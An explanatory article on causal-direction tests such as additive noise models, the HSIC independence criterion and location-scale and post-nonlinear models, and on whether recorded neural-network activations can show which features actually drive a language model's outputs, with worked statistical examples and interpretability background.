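# Causal-direction tests on neural network activations: can observational data show which features drive a model's outputs?

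## What it means for a feature to drive an output, and what an observer can record

Causal-direction tests are statistical procedures for deciding, from recorded data alone, whether variable X causes variable Y or Y causes X. Researchers developed them for cases where an experiment is too expensive, unethical or technically impossible. In a standard exercise, the analyst gets two unlabeled columns, the altitudes and mean temperatures of many weather stations, and has to work out which affects the other. One widely studied procedure, the additive noise test, fits a regression in each direction and checks which direction leaves an error that is independent of the input.

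A neural network computes many intermediate numbers on the way to its output. A lot of them rise and fall with the output, but only some have much influence on it. An engineer who has the network can find out which ones do by changing a number and seeing how the output changes. Someone who has only a recording of the numbers would have to infer the influence from patterns in the data.

### From a prompt to a score

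Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. An activation is any number a network computes internally while processing an input, or a whole vector of such numbers.

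Each layer does two things. Its attention part combines information from the current token position and earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Its second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies the same nonlinear transformation at every position separately and adds its result too. Nothing overwrites the vector; it only accumulates. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write it as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

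hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₗ + mₗ)

where h₀ is the vector for the original token and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer k. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax (take the exponential of each logit, then divide by the total) converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

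A single logit is hard to interpret because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often work with the difference between two logits. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "When Anna and Paul went to the market, Paul gave a book to", where the right continuation is the name that has appeared only once. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.73 on average. A gap of that size makes the right name about 42 times as probable as the wrong one.

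Within one pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so an activation in layer 5 can affect a logit but not the reverse. The logit can affect the next pass indirectly, because the token the model chooses becomes part of the input.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have moved from studying single neurons, meaning single entries in an MLP's internal vector, to studying directions in activation space, because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. A direction φ is a fixed list of weights, and the weighted sum φ·h(x) gives one number for each input x. That number may track a concept, such as the language of the prompt or whether a request is harmful, better than any single neuron does.

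Finding good directions is a job for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on recorded activations. Its encoder converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by z. The classic training objective is to minimise

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so the SAE pays for rebuilding h badly and also for using many or large entries in z. With eight times as many dictionary entries as there are numbers in the vector, a fairly standard ratio, an SAE for GPT-2 small would have 6,144 units. Google has published ready-made SAEs for its open Gemma models under the name Gemma Scope.

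A feature is a direction in activation space or a unit of such a dictionary, treated as one variable with a value on each input. Barez and colleagues define it more narrowly, as something both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, use a purely geometric definition and leave prediction and causal relevance to be shown by evidence. Only the geometric definition is usable when a feature's causal role is in dispute.

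An SAE feature cannot be assumed to affect the network's output, because the training objective above contains no term for that output. A unit can be in the dictionary only because it helps rebuild activations that nothing later in the network depends on. Barez and colleagues also describe defects in the units themselves, including dead units that almost never activate (10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary in a badly tuned SAE), duplicates, and "absorption", where a general feature stays at zero because a more specific one now includes its direction. Absorption is especially awkward for statistical analysis, since the recorded value can be zero when the concept is clearly present.

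### Editing a network

An intervention sets or changes a variable from outside and lets the rest of the computation run. Three forms are common in neural networks. Ablation removes an activation or a feature by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. Patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt.

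Patching is the most targeted of the three. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of finding where a model looks up a landmark's city. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers carry that information. Both prompts are English sentences about a building's location, so the results leave out whatever handles those shared properties.

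To put a number on the result, the researcher picks an output measure m, such as the difference between two logits. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the indirect effect of an internal variable z on a prompt x as

m(x, with z at its natural value) − m(x, with z set to another value)

A feature drives a chosen output if changing the feature's value through a specified intervention changes that output. A feature that is only correlated with the output varies with it across inputs, but editing the feature does not change the output. Almost any edit changes almost every logit slightly, so in practice the distinction depends on the size of the effect.

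It is easy to find features that correlate with an output but have little effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, took the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completed with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A statistical method that uses only recorded data had ranked the SAE features most relevant to the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this case after the fact, as an illustration. Munigety's result on GPT-2 small is similar but less striking. Ablating features that responded very selectively to one name had an effect of about 0.7 logits, but the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts when fifteen of them were ablated together. The more selective features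 also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56, a rough figure from one small model).

The definition says "specified intervention" because different interventions can give different results for the same component. Suppose that either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce an answer. Ablating A alone changes nothing, because B still works, and the same is true of ablating B. An investigator who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But copying A's activation from a prompt where the model gets the answer right into a run where it gets it wrong restores the answer, which shows A's influence. Real networks have similar redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when a researcher disables the main one, making up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect in one study. They also stress that a patching result holds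 for the prompts in the experiment and may not hold for others. A complete claim that a feature drives refusal therefore names the edit, the output measure and the set of prompts.

### What a correlation can mean

Statisticians have a general language for such claims. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation in terms of its direct causes and some unobserved influences, for example

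Y = f(X, U), with U independent of X

An intervention, written do(x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) says that X causes Y if the distribution of Y under do(x) differs from its distribution under do(x′) for some pair of values x and x′.

The distribution of Y under do(x) generally differs from the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. Mooij and colleagues illustrate this with cars. If you look only at cars with a broken starter, you learn about the batteries of those cars. Breaking the starters of all cars would instead show how broken starters affect batteries, and presumably they have no effect.

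When X and Y are correlated, there are four basic explanations, which can also occur in combination:

- X causes Y, as altitude affects temperature.
- Y causes X.
- A hidden common cause, or confounder, affects both. Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, and the likely reason is that larger countries have more of each.
- The data collection selected cases by a common effect of X and Y. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that those with a good battery usually have a broken starter, even if the two faults are unrelated among cars in general.

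The same reasoning applies to a neural network. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph as the causal graph, with each activation as a variable whose equation is the code that computes it. When a feature correlates with an output, the main concern is that a hidden common cause explains the correlation. Suppose an early layer computes that a request mentions a weapon. One later component uses this to raise the logit for a refusal, and another writes it into a feature that nothing downstream depends on. The feature will predict refusals very well even though it doesn't affect them. Selection can also bias the data, for instance if someone saves only the runs in which the model refused.

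A small calculation shows how complete the disguise can be. Take two made-up networks in which every variable follows a normal distribution with mean zero. In the first, a concept Z with variance 1 feeds both the feature and the logit:

X = Z + N and Y = 2Z, where the noise N has variance 0.25

In the second, the feature X has variance 1.25 and drives the logit:

Y = 1.6X + M, where the noise M has variance 0.8

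In both networks X has variance 1.25, Y has variance 4 and their covariance is 2, giving a correlation of 0.89. Because the variables are jointly normal with the same means, these figures determine their joint distribution, so an observer can't tell the networks apart from recordings of X and Y, however many prompts they collect. But raising X by one unit leaves Y unchanged in the first network and raises it by 1.6 in the second. This example is a worst case for causal-direction tests, which exploit nonlinear relationships and non-normal distributions, so it doesn't show how well they work on data with those properties.

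### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung isn't enough to answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with the example of refusal, using h for the activations at some layer.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
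|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal, or the model uses the information at all |
| Intervention | Does replacing h with another value change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the conditions of the test | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result extends to new jailbreaks |
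| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where a jailbreak got through, what change to h would have produced a refusal? | That edit would have caused a refusal in that run | Whether the same edit works on other prompts |

The associational finding is that p(y | h) differs from p(y), and the interventional finding is that p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y). The first can hold without the second. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to a hidden common cause, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both h and refusal.

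The top two rungs, intervention and counterfactual, arguably nearly merge in a network, because an engineer can run the same prompt again with only one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's case with a different treatment. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also needs a model of what should stay fixed when h changes, and they list the conditions under which patching supplies such a model as an open research question. Their caution seems most justified for claims about concepts like honesty, which the code doesn't explicitly define, and less so for claims about a particular activation. The dispute makes no practical difference to an observer who can't edit anything, since that observer can't directly test claims about interventions either.

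Researchers fairly often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human checking, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

### Who can see what

How far up the ladder an investigator can get depends on access to the model. Three levels are enough here:

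- **Outputs only.** The observer sends prompts and sees answers, perhaps with probabilities.
- **Recorded activations.** The observer also gets the values of internal activations while the network runs normally, but can't change them and doesn't have the weights.
- **Full weights.** The observer holds the network itself and can run, edit and differentiate it.

The labels "black-box" and "white-box" fit the lowest and highest levels of access well enough, but "grey-box" has no settled meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses it for access that allows both viewing inner activations and logits and training the model further on custom data, which changes the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to prompts, logs and records of tool use, but not to the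 model's internals. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

With outputs only, there is no internal variable to test. With the full weights, causal-direction tests are hard to justify as a way of finding drivers, because better tools are available. The investigator can patch, ablate or steer and measure the result. A cheaper option is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, for all activations in a single backward pass through the network. Guo and colleagues use it to compute what they call intervention attribution. If H is the activation, Δ(H) the edit and F the output, the attribution is

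α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

that is, the first-order effect of the edit on the output, averaged over prompts. It is an approximation and can fail for large edits, but it describes the network's response to a change. A correlation doesn't.

The case for trying causal-direction tests therefore applies to the middle level, where the observer has data on X and Y but cannot set X. Such an observer can usually still choose the prompts. Choosing a prompt is an intervention on the input, but it changes many features at once, so a change in the output can't simply be attributed to one of them.

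### Which way, and whether at all

Whether there is any influence between X and Y is a separate question from which way it runs. With altitude and temperature, an analyst takes the influence for granted and asks about its direction. With a feature and a logit, the direction is nearly always known, because the feature comes earlier in the computation and the logit cannot have caused it. The unknown is whether the feature affects the logit or merely shares a cause with it.

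Mooij and colleagues note that epidemiologists and economists are often in this second position, where they know the direction beforehand but have to rule out a possible confounder. The tests that Mooij and colleagues study were built for the first position. They choose between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", assuming no hidden common cause, selection or feedback. Some of the tests still picked the right direction reasonably often when the researchers added a hidden common cause to a causally linked pair. But the researchers explicitly do not claim that the tests can distinguish a causal link from a correlation due only to a hidden common cause.

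## How a regression residual can indicate causal direction

Recorded values of two variables fit "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well unless the analyst assumes something about how causes produce effects. The additive noise test assumes that an effect equals a function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. A relationship that has this form in one direction usually doesn't have it in the other, and regression residuals can show which direction has it.

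### Why an assumption is necessary

Imagine a very large set of weather stations. For each station, let U be the fraction of stations at the same altitude that are colder. At every altitude, U takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, so U is independent of altitude. Altitude and U together also determine the temperature: a station at 800 metres with U = 0.9 has the temperature that 90 per cent of stations at 800 metres fall below. Write X for altitude, Y for temperature and F(y | x) for the probability that Y is at most y when X = x. Then

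Y = F⁻¹(U | X), with U = F(Y | X) independent of X

In this model, altitude and independent noise produce temperature. The same construction also works in reverse. For each station, let V be the fraction of stations at the same temperature that are at lower altitudes. V is independent of temperature, and temperature and V together determine altitude. Both models reproduce the data perfectly. They differ only in what they imply about interventions, since heating a station would change its altitude in the reverse model.

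Mooij and colleagues use this construction to show that the joint distribution of X and Y alone doesn't determine the causal direction. Telling the two directions apart requires either interventions or additional assumptions (*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, 2025).

### The additive noise model

The rank construction works for any data because it lets the noise act differently at every value of the input. An additive noise model (ANM) rules that out. The pair satisfies an ANM from X to Y if

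Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X

where f can be any function and N can have any distribution with a finite mean. At each value x, the distribution of Y then has the same shape, and only its position changes with x. Temperatures might scatter by two degrees around the average for their altitude, but they would have to scatter in the same way at 200 metres and at 2,000.

An analyst can check this condition on data. The natural estimate of f(x) is the average of Y among cases with X = x, and the regression residual is Y minus that average. Mooij and colleagues show that an ANM from X to Y exists exactly when this residual is independent of X. Independence is stronger than zero correlation because it requires the residual to have the same distribution at every x.

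An ANM in the reverse direction would be X = g(Y) + M, with M independent of Y. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008) proved in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* that if an ANM holds from X to Y, then generically no ANM holds from Y to X, meaning that exceptions require a special match between f, the distribution of X and the distribution of the noise. This result is the basis for the proposed rule that if an ANM fits in only one direction, that direction is taken as the causal one.

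A model class that is too narrow won't fit real data in either direction, and one that is too broad will fit in both. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect with Causal Velocity Models* (2025) recommends classes that are flexible, "though not infinitely so".

### An example with three values

Let X and N be independent, each equal to −1, 0 or 1 with probability 1/3, and let Y = X + N. The nine combinations of X and N are equally likely.

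In the forward direction, the average of Y given X is X, so the residual is N. The forward model fits because N is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so has a variance of 2/3, whatever X is.

In the backward direction, the analyst predicts X from Y:

| Y | Possible pairs (X, N) | Average of X | Residuals | Variance of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −1/2 | −1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 |
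| 0 | (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) | 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1/2 | −1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The residual depends heavily on Y. If Y is 2, X must be 1 and there is no error, but if Y is 0, X could be anything. So the backward model fails, and the rule correctly identifies X as the cause.

No choice of prediction function would make the backward model's error independent of Y. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) gives the reason in an argument about the "corners" of the joint distribution. Whatever the analyst predicts, the error has one possible value at Y = 2 and three at Y = 0, so it can't be independent of Y.

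A correlation test would not detect this dependence. The averages in the table lie on the line Y/2, so the residual X − Y/2 has zero correlation with Y. Only the change in the residual's spread with Y indicates the causal direction.

If the noise in this example is −3, 0 or 3 instead, an ANM fits in both directions. Y can then take nine values, each of which comes from only one combination of X and N, so Y determines X exactly. The backward error is therefore always zero, which makes it independent of Y. Peters and colleagues worked out every case in which an ANM fits in both directions for integer-valued variables, at least one of which takes finitely many values. The values of X must fall into groups that are shifted copies of each other, f must be constant within each group, and the noise must never bring two groups to the same value of Y. The probabilities within the groups must also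 match.

### The linear-Gaussian exception

The best-known exception is also the model that many applied scientists use by default: a straight line with normally distributed variables. Suppose

Y = αX + N

where X and N are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σ²(X) and σ²(N). The best prediction of X from Y is βY, with

β = Cov(X, Y) / Var(Y) = ασ²(X) / (α²σ²(X) + σ²(N))

Call the backward residual R = X − βY. Its covariance with Y is Cov(X, Y) − β Var(Y), which is zero by the choice of β. R and Y are both weighted sums of X and N, so they are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Therefore

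X = βY + R, with R independent of Y

which is an ANM in the reverse direction. Take the made-up network in which a feature drives a logit through Y = 1.6X + M, where X has variance 1.25 and M has variance 0.8. The formula gives β = 0.5, and R has variance 0.25. No amount of data would allow an additive noise test to choose between this equation and the true one.

The three-value example follows the same derivation until the last step. The backward prediction is again a straight line, and the residual has zero covariance with Y. But X and N aren't normal, so zero covariance doesn't imply independence.

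### How non-normal noise or a curve restores the asymmetry

For a linear relationship with a non-zero slope, a linear ANM exists in the reverse direction if and only if X and N are both normal. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, credit this result to Shimizu and colleagues and derive it from the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is normal. Here the sums are Y = αX + N and the backward residual R = (1 − αβ)X − βN, so if they are independent, X and N must be normal. If the noise is uniform or heavy-tailed, a straight-line fit therefore leaves a residual independent of the predictor only in the true causal direction.

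When Y = f(X) + N, a curved f makes the two causal directions distinguishable even if X and N are normal. Hoyer and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = x + x³, whose slope is 1 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. When the noise is small, the uncertainty in X given Y is about the size of the noise divided by the slope. The residual from predicting X from Y therefore has about four times the spread near x = 0 that it has near x = 1, so it can't be independent of Y.

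Curves that both rise and fall make the asymmetry more obvious. If Y = X² + N, a large Y means X is either clearly positive or clearly negative. The distribution of X given Y then has two humps that move further apart as Y grows, which shifting a fixed shape can't reproduce.

The general theorem of Hoyer and colleagues covers all of these cases. It assumes that the densities are positive everywhere and that the functions are smooth enough to differentiate three times. Write ξ for the logarithm of the density of X and ν for the logarithm of the density of N. If ANMs hold in both directions, then

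ξ‴ = Aξ″ + B

where A and B depend only on f and the noise:

A = f″/f′ − f′ν‴/ν″

B = ν′(f‴ − (f″)²/f′) + f′f″(ν′ν‴/ν″ − 2ν″)

The equation holds at every point where ν″f′ isn't zero, with the derivatives of ξ and f taken at x and those of ν at y − f(x). Given f and the noise, this is a third-order differential equation for ξ, so three numbers determine a solution. The distributions of X that allow a backward model therefore lie in a three-dimensional space within the infinite-dimensional space of all distributions.

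When the variables are normal, the third derivatives of ξ and ν are zero, and ξ″ and ν″ are constants. If x is fixed, ν′ is the only term in the equation that changes with y, so its coefficient, f‴ − (f″)²/f′, must be zero. This leaves f″(ξ″/f′ − 2ν″f′) = 0. Either f″ is zero or f′ is constant, which also makes f″ zero. So f must be a straight line, as Hoyer and colleagues conclude.

There are other exceptions besides the linear-Gaussian one. Hoyer and colleagues give an example with f(x) = −x in which X and N both follow the skewed Gumbel distribution. Fitting X from Y with a straight line leaves a residual that depends on Y, but the curve g(y) = log(1 + exp(−y)) leaves one that is fully independent of Y. Peters and colleagues show that this requires an exact match between the exponential terms in the two densities and the slope of f. They also report Zhang and Hyvärinen's finding that,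 under mild conditions, every exception falls into one of five classes, all of which require special distributions and a strictly increasing or decreasing f.

Exact exceptions are therefore rare, but data that come close to one are a problem in practice. Hoyer and colleagues simulated y = x + bx³ + n with 300 data points per run, varying both the curvature b and how far the distributions were from normal. Their method found the right direction when the curvature or the departure from normality was large enough. Near the linear-Gaussian case, the backward residual is almost independent of Y, and a few hundred points are too few to detect the remaining dependence.

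### The regress-and-test procedure

Mooij and colleagues set out the general procedure as follows:

1. Take one set of data for fitting and another for testing, usually by splitting the sample in half.
2. On the fitting data, regress Y on X to get an estimated curve f̂, and regress X on Y to get ĝ.
3. On the test data, compute the residuals Y − f̂(X) and X − ĝ(Y).
4. Measure how strongly Y − f̂(X) depends on X, and how strongly X − ĝ(Y) depends on Y.
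5. Choose the direction in which the dependence is weaker.

The analyst can use any regression method that can fit a curve. Hoyer and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a flexible method that favours smooth functions. They fitted and tested on the same data, which is also allowed, but they warn that an overfitted curve can make a wrong model look acceptable.

The usual measure for step 4 is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For each pair of weather stations, it compares how similar their altitudes are with how similar their residuals are. If the residual is independent of altitude, these two similarities are unrelated, so stations at similar altitudes are no more likely than others to have similar residuals. HSIC adds up the departures from this over all pairs.

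A function called a kernel defines the similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(u, u′) = exp(−(u − u′)² / 2w²)

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width w. If k is the kernel for the input X, l is the kernel for the residual R, and (X′, R′) is a second, independent data point, then

HSIC = E[k(X, X′) l(R, R′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(R, R′)] − 2E[E(k(X, X′) | X) E(l(R, R′) | R)]

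With suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, HSIC is zero if and only if the input X and the residual R are independent. To estimate HSIC from n data points, the analyst makes an n-by-n table of pairwise similarities for X and another for R. The analyst then shifts the entries of the X table so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies each entry by the matching entry in the R table, and divides the sum of these products by (n − 1)².

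The three-value example is small enough to work out exactly. Use the simplest possible kernel, equal to 1 if two values are the same and 0 otherwise. HSIC then reduces to a sum over all combinations of an input value and a residual value:

HSIC = Σ (P(input, residual) − P(input) P(residual))²

In the forward direction, every term is zero. In the backward direction, the combination of Y = 2 and residual 0 has probability 1/9, but independence would require 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27. Adding up the squared differences for all 25 combinations gives 424/6561, or about 0.065. HSIC detects the dependence that correlation does not, so the procedure picks X → Y.

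Another usable score besides HSIC is the entropy of the input plus the entropy of the residual, where entropy measures how spread out and unpredictable a variable is. This sum equals the joint entropy of X and Y, which is the same in both directions, plus the dependence between input and residual. The direction with the lower sum therefore has less dependence. Mooij and colleagues note that entropies take less computation than HSIC but can be quite sensitive to rounding in the data.

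### Comparing scores and testing the fit

Step 5 always gives an answer, barring an exact tie, because one score will be lower than the other even if both are poor. Hoyer and colleagues originally proposed a more cautious procedure, which first tests whether X and Y are related. If they are, it tests each direction separately and accepts a model only if the data don't contradict the independence of its residual. Their test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much dependence by chance if the residual were independent. A very small p-value is a reason to reject the model.

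With two tests there are four possible results. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, work out what each one means:

| Model X → Y | Model Y → X | Conclusion from testing | Conclusion from comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rejected | Rejected | X → Y | Usually X → Y |
| Rejected | Not rejected | Y → X | Usually Y → X |
| Rejected | Rejected | None: the model class is probably wrong | Whichever fits less badly |
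| Not rejected | Not rejected | None: too few data, or close to an exception | Whichever scores slightly better |

The two rules can give different results on real data. For 349 German weather stations, Hoyer and colleagues found a p-value of 0.017 for the model "altitude causes temperature" and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the reverse. Comparing the p-values clearly favours the correct direction, but testing each model at the conventional 5 per cent level would reject both and give no answer.

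Data from the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone show that choosing the model with the higher p-value can give the wrong causal direction. Hoyer and colleagues first paired the length of each eruption with the wait that followed it. The model in which the eruption affects the wait had a p-value of 0.5 and the reverse model had 4.4 × 10⁻⁹, so comparing the p-values and testing each model separately both give a direction that matches the order of events. They then paired each wait with the length of the eruption after it. The model in which the wait affects the eruption had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, and the reverse model had 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Choosing the higher p-value would imply that an eruption causes the wait before it, but Hoyer and colleagues rejected both models.

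Mooij and colleagues preferred to compare the two directions because the analyst has only the residuals from an estimated curve, and errors in that curve can distort the independence test. If the curve is slightly too low at high altitudes, the residuals there will be slightly too high, so they will depend on altitude even if the real noise doesn't. The test's usual threshold may then be too strict and reject correct models. They knew of no theory for setting a better threshold, so they assumed that exactly one direction fits, which makes a threshold unnecessary.

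Statisticians have since made progress on this problem. *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (2023) develops a test of fit that uses resampled residuals and returns the set of directions the data don't rule out. For two variables, that set can contain either direction alone, both or neither. Prakash and colleagues test the shape of the curve and the independence of the residual together. They also recommend repeating the whole analysis on many resampled versions of the data and reporting how often each of these four results occurs. The method in El Bouchattaoui's *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) compares scores but names a direction only if the difference is larger than one would expect from data with no directional asymmetry.

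Abstaining seems right when both models are rejected or neither is, at least if someone is going to act on the answer. Comparing scores makes sense only when there is good reason to believe that one of the two models is roughly correct. Testing gives fewer answers than comparing scores, and more data won't always help, because real relationships are rarely exactly additive and a large sample will eventually expose any fixed flaw in a model. In many applications, the software has made the choice between testing and comparing. Prakash and colleagues found that common packages return the direction with the smaller dependence and have no option for an inconclusive result.

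### What the consistency theorem assumes

Mooij and colleagues proved that the procedure with HSIC scores is consistent, meaning that the probability that it picks the correct direction of the ANM approaches 1 as the sample grows. The main difficulty in the proof is the error in the estimated curves. They show that this error changes HSIC by at most a constant times the error's typical size, so the change disappears as the curves improve. The theorem does not give a sufficient sample size, and it covers only kernels with a fixed width, whereas analysts often choose the width from the data.

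The theorem has these conditions:

- **An ANM in exactly one direction.** The joint distribution of X and Y satisfies an ANM from X to Y or from Y to X, but not both.
- **Independent data points.** All of them come from the same distribution, and none affects another.
- **Adequate regression.** The estimated curves approach the true averages in both directions as the sample grows.
- **A suitable kernel.** It must be bounded, non-negative and free of sudden jumps, and it must be able to detect every kind of dependence. The Gaussian kernel qualifies.

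These conditions concern only the distribution of the data. Reading the direction of the ANM as the direction of causation requires more:

- **A causal link.** X and Y are related because one of them causes the other.
- **No hidden common cause.** If an unrecorded Z affects both X and Y, part of its influence on Y generally ends up in the residual, which then depends on X even if X really does cause Y.
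- **No selection.** Suppose that in the three-value example someone keeps only the cases where Y is at least 1. If X is 0, the noise must be 1, but if X is 1, the noise can be 0 or 1. The noise is no longer independent of the cause.
- **No feedback.** If Y also affects X, the noise in Y reaches X.

Mooij and colleagues also assume that the recorded values have no measurement error, because the effect depends on the true value of the cause, not the recorded one.

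Even with all of this in place, the causal reading depends on a judgement about what is likely. In *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models*, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2012) consider what happens if the true mechanism isn't an identifiable ANM. If models fit in both directions or in neither, a careful analyst draws no conclusion about direction. But if X causes Y by some other mechanism and the data happen to fit an ANM only from Y to X, the analyst will confidently infer the wrong direction.

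Peters and colleagues consider this unlikely, following an argument by Janzing and Steudel that it would require a precise match between the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect. The three-value example shows how precise the match must be. Suppose that Y is really the cause. It takes the values −2 to 2 with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and it produces X with exactly the spreads listed in the table. The data would be identical to those from Y = X + N, and the test would wrongly identify X as the cause. If the mechanism stayed the same but the five values of Y were equally likely, the possible values of Y given X = 0 (−1, 0 and 1) would have probabilities 3/8, 2/8 and 3/8. Given X = 1, the possible values (0, 1 and 2) would have probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. These two distributions have different shapes, so the ANM from X to Y would no longer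 fit. The ANM from Y to X wouldn't fit either, and with enough data an analyst who tests both models would abstain.

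## Tests for changing noise, noiseless relations and many variables

An additive noise test can reject both directions even when X causes Y, because the noise may not simply add to X's effect. Researchers have therefore built tests on broader models, each of which drops one of the additive model's requirements. In a neural network, the "noise" in the relation between a feature and a logit is the combined effect of everything else that varies from prompt to prompt, and the network's design does not guarantee that this simply adds to the feature's own effect.

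### Noise that grows or shrinks with the cause

An ANM requires Y to scatter in the same way at every value of X. A location-scale noise model lets a second function of the cause stretch or shrink the noise:

Y = f(X) + g(X)N, with g(X) > 0 and N independent of X

If g is constant, this is an ordinary ANM. If it isn't, the spread of the usual residual changes with X, so the analyst has to divide by that spread. Klippert, Huynh and Marx (2026), in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression*, give a short derivation that they credit to Sun and Schulte. The average of Y given X is f(X) + g(X)E[N] and its standard deviation is g(X)Sd(N), so

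(Y − E[Y | X]) / Sd(Y | X) = (N − E[N]) / Sd(N)

The right-hand side doesn't contain X. The test computes this standardised residual in both directions and checks whether it is independent of the input, for instance with HSIC.

Even when the spread of the noise can change, some pairs fit the model in only one direction. In the three-value example, the backward error has two possible values at Y = 1 and three at Y = 0. Stretching can't turn two values into three, so the location-scale model still fits only from X to Y.

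In *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022), Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues derived a differential equation that every reversible case must satisfy, and concluded that only "pathological" cases do. They knew of no complete list of these cases. Their theorem requires X to have unlimited range, so it does not cover a uniformly distributed X.

The spread is harder to estimate than the average. Immer and colleagues assume normal noise and estimate the two together. Klippert and colleagues avoid that assumption by using percentiles. At any x, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of Y is the spread at x times a constant, and the constant doesn't affect independence. They get the percentiles from TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table of data without further training.

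Changing noise is plausible in transformers because they multiply quantities as well as add them. Attention multiplies information from earlier positions by weights that depend on the prompt, and most models rescale the residual stream before each layer. A feature that affects these multipliers changes how strongly other features influence a logit, which changes the logit's scatter.

### A function applied after the noise

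Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, study a model in which a further function distorts the sum of the cause's effect and the noise:

Y = f₂(f₁(X) + N), with N independent of X and f₂ invertible

The distortion f₂ might come from a measuring instrument. To test the model, the analyst looks for functions l₁ and l₂ that make l₂(Y) − l₁(X) as independent of X as possible. Zhang and Hyvärinen use small neural networks for both functions and train them to minimise the mutual information, a measure of dependence, between this difference and X. They then test whether the difference is independent of X, and repeat the procedure with X and Y swapped.

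A simple case is Y = exp(X + N), where the noise multiplies Y instead of adding to it. If X and N are normal, an ordinary additive noise test will strongly favor the wrong direction. The logarithm of Y is X + N, which is jointly normal with X, so X = β log Y + R for some R independent of Y. This is an ANM from Y to X. No ANM fits from X to Y, because the scatter of Y grows with X. The post-nonlinear model fits in both directions, so using it leaves the direction undecided instead of giving a wrong answer.

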